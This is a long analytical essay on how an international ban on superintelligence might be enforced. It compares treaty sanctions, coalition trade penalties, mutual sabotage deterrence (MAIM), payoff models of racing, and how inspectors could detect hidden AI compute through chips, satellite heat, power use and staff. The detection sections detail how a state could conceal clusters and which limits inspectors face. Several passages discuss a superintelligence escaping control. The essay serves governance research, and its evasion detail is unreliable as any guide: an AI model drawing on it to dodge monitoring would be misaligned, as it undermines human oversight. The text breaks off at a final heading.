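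Companies could evade the limits without such help. The critic imagines a laboratory that trains several models below the licensing threshold on gray-market chips, passes an audit, and then merges the models into a much more capable one. Merging separately trained models usually improves capability far less than that. But the critic is right that a regulator that relies on a company's own safety committee will learn only what the company wants it to know.

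The hardest case is defection by the national leadership. China has reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, but that reason weakens as its own chip factories improve. The critic doesn't think China is unusual in this. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it came to value missile defenses more than the treaty.

The suggested redesign would require competence and transparency instead of independence. It is modeled on China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors already work alongside agencies that answer to the Party. Foreign experts could supply equipment, training and standard procedures, described as technical support, which would let them see more of what local officials do. Party committees inside AI companies could report violations to Beijing. To keep Beijing itself in the treaty, members would prepare sanctions and trade restrictions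 from the start, along with rewards such as advanced chips with built-in controls, positions in GUARD and a share of the profits from safe AI.

Most of this would help if Beijing wanted to comply. Miotti had told the Future of Life Institute that major governments find a way once they decide to act, and the example of the smog inspectors supports this. But centralization would make the last problem worse, because a leadership that can force Hebei to report honestly can also order everyone involved in a secret project to keep quiet. Only outside pressure would then remain, and the redesign depends on China still needing what other countries can withhold.

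### Miotti's argument in 2026

By June 2026 Miotti was presenting a ban as a matter of national security, arguing that no government has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower its security forces. Miotti wanted the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home, adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere, and negotiate a treaty with other countries on that basis.

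Miotti does not say which of the possible responses to an outsider would come first or what would trigger it. Miotti writes that the size of AI data centers makes "monitoring, and potential intervention, possible", but "intervention" could mean anything from a power cut to an airstrike. A government thinking of defecting could not tell from the essay what would happen to it.

If monitoring fails within a few years, as Miotti warns it could, the 20-year ban in *A Narrow Path* would outlast the method of enforcing it. Miotti proposes acting before then. An early treaty could slow the spread of chips and restrict research on better algorithms, but it would need another means of detection in its later years.

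Miotti admits that Washington has little interest in international cooperation, but replies that people said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record shows restraint in using nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence has to prevent states from building it. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Politics in smaller countries is more encouraging, with more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada calling for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban.

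### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

The coalition proposal describes what middle powers could do about superintelligence, even though lawmakers in London or Ottawa cannot stop a data center in Texas. These states have too few resources to win a race to superintelligence and too little influence to end one alone. The proposal predicts that if they do nothing, they will fall back on what it calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a state allies itself with one superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. This wager fails if superintelligence kills everyone, even for a state that sided with the winner.

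The coalition would focus on recruiting states and leave verification to a separate agreement, such as the inspection articles of the MIRI draft. Its obligations would begin once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, members could show that they were willing to take part without giving anything up or provoking a superpower.

The coalition's thresholds for economic output and population affect which countries it needs. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce about 30% of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries. The European Union and India could barely meet both thresholds by themselves. Because the Netherlands is in the Union, the two could stop exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, but they could not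 take back the chips that American and Chinese companies already own.

After activation, coalition members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to every state outside the coalition, whatever that state was doing, and would restrict imports of its AI services. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bars members from trading certain dangerous chemicals with states outside it. The import restrictions are meant mainly to reduce AI companies' revenue. An American company that had lost its European and Indian customers would find it harder to pay for the next data center.

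Further penalties depend on conduct. The agreement would define red lines for AI research outside the verification system and attach a response to each. As a state's research became more dangerous, members would go through these steps:

1. **Tighter export controls**, beyond those that apply to all outsiders.
2. **Targeted sanctions** on particular people, companies or sectors.
3. **Broad embargoes** on trade with the country.
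4. **Full economic isolation.**

Members would take each step together. The target could then see in advance the penalty for its next violation, and would have to spread its retaliation across the coalition instead of punishing one country. This applies Yudkowsky's argument for predictable force to trade. Acting together also makes the threat depend on the least willing member. The European Union needs all 27 of its governments to agree to sanctions, and a superpower could offer any one of them a good deal in exchange for refusing. One of the proposal's defenders suggested very heavy penalties for members that desert the coalition.

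In the proposal, force comes after economic isolation. Members would recognize extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right of self-defense against it. The proposal is mostly about trade, but its position on force is close to the MIRI draft's. In discussion, the same defender expected that at least some of the penalties would have to be used, and said that in a bad case economic measures might slow the superpowers' projects while middle powers prepared a more serious military deterrent.

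Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes the paper to ControlAI and Conjecture, another AI safety organization. Leicht calls the paper admirably honest about what such a strategy requires, which is that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in the United States, until recently their ally. He sees no way Washington would let another country dictate its AI policy, because control over AI is too important strategically and defying foreigners is an easy political win at home.

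This seems right about the first years of a coalition. Many of its likely members depend on American troops, weapons or cloud computing, which Washington could threaten to withdraw. The hope behind the proposal is that the superpowers' incentives will change as the coalition grows. If China were losing the race, it could join and help isolate the United States, leaving it to face the rest of the world alone. The United States could do the same to China if it were behind. The power that is behind has more reason to join, so the coalition's best chance may be to recruit it.

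It would have to do so early. The authors believe that whoever fully automates AI research will gain a lead that only grows, and that a superpower close to this point would accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. Nobody has shown that such a lead would keep growing, and competitors have so far tended to catch up, but believing in it would be enough for a leader to ignore an embargo. The authors say diplomacy and trade might be enough for an early agreement, while a late one would probably need harsher measures. AI already does part of the work of building its successors, so the early period may be ending.

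### A slowdown that no state can safely break

Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors would make the agreement itself less demanding. They recommend the scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the slowdown. Kokotajlo calls the deal between the United States and China the least bad plan he knows of, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A state that kept to the deal would still get very rich, since the economy might double every year.

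According to Buteau's summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan combines chip tracking, data center monitoring, controls on training runs, audits and treaty enforcement so that no state could safely turn a large cluster into a sudden superintelligence project. It would also let more companies and countries come close to the leaders. A defector would then start with a smaller advantage, but more countries would be in a position to defect.

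The plan's transparency involves a similar trade-off. AI developers would publish their research ideas, which would make it harder to hide a dangerous project and easier for outsiders to judge whether a system is safe. Critics of the plan fear that someone will discover an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and that publishing it would make it available to every possible defector. One critic proposed restricting such knowledge to cleared researchers, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another reader of the AI Futures Project scenario pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could run it in secret.

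Readers also disagreed about whether either power would want to cheat. Some thought that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would be too frightened to break it. Others replied that fear would only lead them to agree on a lower limit, and that each would still gain an advantage by going slightly above it. The second argument is stronger for small violations, which add little danger but still give an advantage. A leader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to build it secretly, but might well allow a model somewhat better than the rival's.

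### What less reliance on force gains and loses

A treaty without an article on airstrikes would be easier to sign because no government would have to tell its parliament that it had agreed in advance to let other members bomb its data centers. Mistakes would also do less harm. If a suspicious building turns out to house a weather-forecasting computer, the coalition can lift its sanctions and pay compensation, whereas an airstrike may have killed the staff. And a state can refuse to trade with a nuclear power without having to plan for nuclear retaliation, so countries such as Canada and Brazil could take part in some kind of enforcement.

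The drawback is a weaker threat. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that restraint probably requires credible deterrence, including military force in extreme cases, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it. But it adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This reasoning applies better to the United States and China than to a coalition of middle powers. The United States would give up a leading industry by signing, so signing would show that its leaders were seriously worried. A country with no leading AI company gives up much less, so its signature is only weak evidence that it would accept a recession, or an American tariff, to punish another country.

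The plans are more similar than their emphasis suggests. Scher and colleagues also start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and the coalition proposal also ends with self-defense. They differ most in what happens if sanctions fail and the project continues. Under the MIRI draft, a government considering an attack would have agreed rules on evidence, proportion and when to stop, and the target would have known those rules for years. Miotti's 2026 essay sets no such rules, so both sides would have to guess, and a wrong guess could start a war.

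## Restraint without treaty enforcement: mutual sabotage and self-interest

The MIRI draft and the ControlAI plans both assume that a ban needs members who agree to punish whoever breaks it. Two other positions don't rely on such an agreement. The first is that rival powers will sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, whether or not a treaty allows them to. The second is that a government that understands superintelligence will not want to build it, so it mainly needs evidence that its rivals are holding back too.

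### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with the only superintelligence could overpower all others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. Rivals would not trust its promises to use that power peacefully, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this sabotage would have less reason to start such a project.

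The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, because the state may be unable to resist once it has.

The steps begin with espionage, which governments already practice. If spies find an alarming project, their government can sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training. It can then turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

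Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are advocating attacks. They compare their paper to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence, which described a standoff without recommending war. But they also recommend ways to keep a standoff over AI stable. They say governments should tell each other in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They also want governments to improve their means of sabotage, build data centers far from cities, find ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them.

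Suppose American intelligence reports that a Chinese company has set ten thousand AI agents to work on its next model without human supervision. Under the MIRI draft, the United States could cite the treaty's limits and ask for an inspection. Under MAIM, China has broken no rule, because the two countries never agreed on one. The United States decides for itself whether the project is dangerous, how to damage it and when to stop, and no court or council reviews the decision. The MIRI draft also lets a party act alone, but only after trying other measures where possible, and within limits on what it may attack.

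The lack of rules has some advantages. MAIM can reach states that would never sign a treaty, and no superpower can veto it. It could also start immediately, since governments already employ the spies and hackers it would need.

Mutual sabotage is an incomplete substitute for a ban, however, because a state has most reason to sabotage a rival that is pulling ahead. A defender of the paper, commenting on a critical essay, accepted that the incentive is weaker if the gap between the two countries is sure to stay small. Two powers advancing at the same speed might therefore leave each other alone until both had superintelligence. Their only reason to intervene would be the fear that the other side would lose control of its AI.

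### Unclear red lines and poor visibility

A threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that the start of a recursion, in which AI improves AI, is about the last moment anyone could act, and that a fast recursion might leave no time at all. There may also be no clear starting point, because AI takes over research gradually. Deterrence theorists call this salami slicing, since no single step seems large enough to justify an attack. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly said how much automation of AI research it would tolerate.

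Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it must be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Governments can clarify their positions through regular talks, and if the talks fail, a small act of sabotage would show that the other side had gone too far.

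The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Everyone notices a national blackout, so only the response is uncertain. With automated research, governments might also disagree about whether the triggering event has happened. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, may not be a single event or observable by other states.

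Even with a clear line, a government has to know when its rival has crossed it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. American spies might also count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that makes them far more useful. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers relied on better algorithms rather than more hardware.

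Each government would also know that its rival could make these mistakes. If Beijing thinks Washington may be about to attack by mistake, it has a reason to attack first, and so does Washington if it suspects Beijing. Spying might calm these fears, but an agent who reports on a rival's progress can also steal the model. The paper's defender counted such theft as another way of maiming a project, since it closes the gap between the two states. Theft may remove one state's lead, but it also gives a second state the dangerous model.

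Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to talk, be open about their projects and verify each other's claims, which would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. This is a good argument for MAIM over an unrestrained race, but a weaker one for MAIM over a treaty, which would give governments inspectors and an agreed limit before they had to consider force.

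MAIM's proponents also see it as a path to such a treaty, because the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a project it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The state could instead threaten unrelated targets, such as other industries, but that would be ordinary coercion and much more likely to start a war. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large collections of chips. Outsiders can observe these more easily, and MIRI's treaty regulates both.

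### Why a threatened state might race anyway

Nuclear deterrence works partly because an attacker would lose something that it could have kept by doing nothing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND argue, in a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that MAIM lacks this feature. A state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or a rival destroys it, so if it would lose nothing else, it might as well continue the program.

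Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all talks and kept building through several rounds of sabotage, other governments would have much better evidence of its intentions. Delaying a defector and learning about it are real benefits, but a ban would still need some way to stop it.

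*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that for mutual sabotage to work, AI projects would need enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so much that rival governments could no longer see in and sabotage them. Few companies could aim for that range, and few governments would order them to. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to racing, but warns that it could become dangerously unstable if better defenses ruled out covert sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving only missiles.

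A leading state might prefer defending its AI projects to accepting mutual sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could protect its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) without clear red lines, and it would preserve the chance of an American victory. They also doubt that states would act in time, because governments see training an AI as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this attitude to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do.

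Deterrence succeeds when nobody has to carry out the threat, but there is some reason to expect that states would carry out threats of sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single round of competition between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Similarly, MIRI reports that people playing the two governments in exercises often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them. One model and a few games don't settle whether real attacks could be more effective, but they suggest that a standoff could turn into a long covert conflict.

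Two RAND proposals would reduce the motive for attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who was also one of the RAND critics of MAIM, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. A country that expects to withstand whatever a rival does with advanced AI has less reason to bomb the rival's data centers. This seems sensible for systems that people control, but resilience offers little protection if MIRI is right that a superintelligence would escape control and that nobody could contain it.

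### A version with an international body

A 2026 variant, multi-sovereign MAIM, would combine sabotage with an institution. Participating states would concentrate most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few remote sites, where an international organization would supervise development and use. If a state broke the rules, the organization could restrict its access to the best models and, in serious cases, to computing power in general.

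Member states could also act without the organization. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could together trigger remote switches that turn off the chips. As a last resort, states with suitable weapons could strike the sites. This option would also protect them if one country took control of the organization.

The low threshold avoids the veto that weakens the MIRI draft. But the United States and China would probably be less willing to join, because they would have to hand over most of their best chips and let a minority of smaller states switch those chips off. A government willing to accept those terms would probably also accept a ban.

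### Why racing could be self-defeating

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the usual case for an American race to superintelligence count against racing. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If these hold, the paper argues, an American project would have to overcome three dangers.

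The first danger of a US project to win the race to superintelligence is war. China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it while they still could. Tight secrecy would not solve this, because a project of that size would be hard to hide, and weak secrecy would let China steal the research and keep up. The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that nobody else can catch up, which would leave little time to make the system safe. The third danger is that even a successful project would give a few people in the United States overwhelming power over everyone else, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

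Many people think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to refrain if the other refrains. Suppose the payoffs to one state are as follows, with higher numbers better:

| | The other state refrains | The other state builds |
|---|---|---|
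| **This state refrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state builds** | 3 | 1 |

Building alone is worth less than mutual restraint because of the three dangers. Refraining while the other state builds is the worst outcome, because the state risks catastrophe without any chance of winning. If the other state refrains with probability *p*, refraining is worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Refraining is better when *p* is above 50%.

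How confident a state must be that the other will refrain depends on how bad a race would be. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a race and 0 for refraining while the other builds. A state should then refrain if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification can work even if it is far from perfect.

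In another of their examples, the United States cares only about survival. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because that is the smaller risk. If inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, it would refrain. The inspections would work only by changing what Washington believed, without anyone punishing or threatening China.

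Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty would probably need little enforcement. They mention Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes and reply that, once leaders understood the danger, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". Their position is closer to MAIM than it first appears, because they still count on leaders to fear an attack, even though they don't want a treaty to organize the threat.

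### When building looks better

The result changes if building alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Building is then worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more than the 4*p* from refraining. Each state does better by building even if it is certain the other will not, so perfect inspections would make no difference. The dispute is therefore mostly about what leaders believe superintelligence would do for whoever builds it.

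Using formal models, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though countries may still race. The basic model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it can compare a careful race with a reckless one but can't represent a successful ban.

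Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do allow states to pause. They assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and ask how bad that catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, for a pause to be rational. They consider two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology. Under their formulas, both states race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other does, as in *The Manhattan Trap*. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

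A state with a large lead may be safe enough to pause, but the state behind may use the pause to catch up. This complicates any plan to start a coalition by recruiting whichever superpower is losing, because that country has good reason both to sign a treaty that stops its rival and to cheat on it.

Roussel and colleagues think a rational pause is becoming more likely because concern about losing control is rising. Their evidence includes public letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and President Biden's executive order that year. The letters and polls show greater concern, but the government actions are weaker evidence because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and rejected international AI governance in September 2026.

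Fear of catastrophe may also restrain states less than it did in the nuclear standoff. In the model of nuclear war in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state attacks first only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *I* is the cost of acting, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *π* is the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. This threshold rises with *D*, so a state has more reason to wait when retaliation would be worse. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth about 12 when *π* is 90%, and 910 when *π* is only 10%.

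In an AI race, waiting gives no such protection. If the leader loses control, the state that waited suffers the same disaster, and if the leader keeps control, it can dominate that state. So a government that is terrified of superintelligence may still race because it doesn't trust the other side to stop. This supports Katzke and Futerman on the importance of verification. Without it, making leaders afraid of superintelligence will not be enough to stop them from racing.

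### Leaders who believe wrongly

MIRI's treaty team agrees that a leader who understood superintelligence as they do would not want to build it. They want enforcement for leaders who lack that understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Suppose that controlling the only superintelligence is worth 6 and extinction is worth 0. A leader who sees even odds values building alone at 3, as in the table. The leader in their example values it at 5.7 and would build regardless of what the other state did, even though both leaders want the same things.

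This can happen even when both leaders are rational, because they are reasoning correctly from different beliefs. Inspections would not correct the mistake, since they show what a rival is doing, not whether superintelligence can be controlled. A government might also listen most to the people who expect to profit from the project. MIRI adds that fear, ambition and pressure at home could push leaders to take risks they would normally avoid.

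Leaders may also value the outcome differently than their countries do. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a harm because it could destroy American democracy. A president who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit, and so might an authoritarian ruler worried about a coup. Their model leaves out this temptation because it treats each state as a single actor that wants to survive.

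Enforcement can help in these cases because it changes the payoff even if leaders' beliefs about AI stay the same. If other states imposed a penalty worth 2 on a lone builder, the overconfident leader would value building alone at 3.7, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. The leader would then refrain if at least 77% confident that the other state was refraining too. But the leader must also expect to be caught. With only an even chance of discovery, the expected penalty falls to 1, and building is again the better choice whatever the other state does.

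## Can inspections find a secret project in time?

Whether a defecting state expects to be caught depends mostly on inspections, the first step on the escalation ladder. To catch it, other states have to learn which building to search and get inside while the computers are still running.

### What gives a hidden project away

Chips are the easiest thing to track because so few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because a developer could spread one training run over many buildings. Sales records show who bought most existing chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners.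 They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. However, Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the chips to the buildings that house them, though it looked only for large sites.

Heat makes large sites visible from space. A data center with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which ends up as heat, and the cooling equipment looks out of place beside a building of 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Inspectors can also use satellite images to check owners' claims about large sites. The Federation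 of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and finds inconsistencies.

Electricity records might reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses close at night, so their average use is only about half their peak. Of 796 larger buildings in one sample, six had a profile as flat as a training cluster's. Utilities already use electricity data to find hidden sites. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at perhaps 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 H100s. The utility BC Hydro compared the electricity entering an area with the total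 on its customers' meters, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

A more careful cheat would put the chips inside a factory or hospital that uses far more power than they do. Inspectors would then have to visit buildings in person, but not all of them. Suppose that 100,000 buildings could each hide a cluster of 16 chips. To have a 95% chance of finding a single hidden cluster, inspectors would need to search 95,000 buildings. But a run on 1,000 chips would need about 62 clusters, and finding any one of them would expose the project. If inspectors search a fraction *f* of the buildings at random, they miss every cluster with probability (1 − *f*)⁶², which falls to 5% when *f* is 4.7%, or 4,700 buildings. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency carries out now.

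This is encouraging if a company is cheating, but much less so if the government is. BC Hydro wanted to catch the thieves, while a government hiding its own project could falsify the records. It could also build a private power plant, a possibility Parshall sets aside. The MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so nearly all of the 30,000 visits would be made by domestic inspectors, who would work for the suspected government.

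A state hiding a project would find its staff harder to control than its electricity meters. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Foreign intelligence services could notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb project because articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. Under the draft, inspectors could also interview researchers, and an engineer frightened by a secret project could seek asylum abroad. Data center builders, chip repairers and cooling technicians are useful witnesses too. A small project needs fewer of these people, so it has fewer potential whistleblowers.

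Inspectors also need to search declared data centers, because a secret second cluster could share their power supply and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking the buildings' designs for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Its plan relies on about 99% of AI computing power being in large data centers that owners could declare, 80,000 Hours reports. A member of MIRI's treaty team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the search. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying to conceal a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000, though the upper end would be difficult.

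Accounting for a high percentage of chips is less reassuring than it sounds, because the danger depends on the number still missing. If inspectors missed 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would be unaccounted for, and the same percentage would leave more missing as the total grows. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of discovery.

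All these figures are judgments based on public information, not results from trials in which one team hid a data center and another tried to find it. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding secret projects than the public researchers, and a determined government may be better at hiding one than the researchers assume. Governments could run such trials now, without a treaty, and would learn more from them than from another round of estimates.

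### Hours, weeks or years

Whether inspectors find a secret project in time depends on how many chips it has. In a well-run training job, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 40% of its top speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, therefore takes 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × *N*) seconds on *N* chips. The table compares the training times for this run and one a thousand times larger with the schedule that Scher and colleagues suggest for finding clusters once the treaty takes effect.

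| H100s in the cluster | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Target for finding clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 790 years | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months | 1 day |

Scher and colleagues assume that a developer would use less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chips' speed, and would keep the chips busier. These assumptions make their times about 2.5 times shorter, so 1,000 chips would reach the limit in 12 days and 16 chips in two years. Inspectors who met the targets would still find most clusters just before the clusters could finish a prohibited run. The largest clusters could finish within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. The treaty text is more lenient than the schedule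 because it gives governments 120 days to declare their clusters. Even on the slower estimate, 1,000 undeclared chips could complete four runs at the limit in that time.

The draft's challenge inspections are fast enough for some of these projects and far too slow for others. After the Executive Council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. If the other parties learn about a run on 1,000 chips in its first week or two, inspectors can arrive long before it ends. With 10,000 chips, the host would finish before the five-day deadline for answering a complaint. With 100,000, it could start after the Council's decision and still finish before inspectors entered the site.

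A finished training run at 10²⁴ FLOP would break the treaty, but that limit is a precaution, and there is no reason to think such a run would produce superintelligence. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and none was superintelligent. *A Narrow Path* prohibits training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would take that much compute, more, or a new kind of algorithm instead. If it takes about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need eight years, and inspectors could make many mistakes and still find it in time. A state that hid 300,000 chips and could run them together would need about three months.

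Parshall asks where an American developer could hide a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that finished within two years. The run would need about 20,000 H100s on generous assumptions about their speed, or 40,000 at the speed used here. The smaller cluster would draw 32 MW, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to disguise it. Most are refineries, steel mills, chemical plants and other well-documented sites, and inspectors could visit all fifty in a few weeks.

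The two-year window comes from a simple model. If hardware, algorithms and budgets together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run that lasts *T* years and ends on a fixed date achieves progress proportional to *T* × *e*^(−*gT*), since a longer run has to start with older methods. Progress is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Parshall uses a *g* of 0.49 a year for a world with a MIRI-style treaty, which gives about two years. A very slow run on a very small cluster would be easy to hide, but later runs using newer methods would overtake it.

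A cheating state would also not need to start from scratch. The draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty, and 1,000 chips could exceed it in three days. This may be the more worrying case, because the state could start with the best model in the world.

### Better algorithms shrink the target

If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a project that now needs 10,000 chips, enough for satellites to detect, will need 1,000 after about two years and 100 after about four, few enough to fit in a shipping container.

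Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate in the MIRI report. Another jump of that size would immediately shorten the treaty's useful life by two years, and inspectors might not know it had happened.

The threefold rate, which Parshall still uses for 2026, may already be too low if AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei reports. If the yearly gain were tenfold, the 10,000-chip project could run on 100 chips after two years instead of four.

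A treaty can respond by lowering its limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) finds that treaty proposals generally expect periodic revisions, and cites one recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body tighten them immediately for 30 days. But a lower limit works only if inspectors can find the smaller clusters it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would hold up better, since neither depends on building size.

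The other answer is to slow algorithmic progress. Parshall assumes that a treaty restricting research would cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold. The number of chips the project needs would then take almost six years, rather than two, to fall from 10,000 to 1,000. Finding the chips therefore depends partly on stopping research, which is harder to police.

### When the researchers are machines

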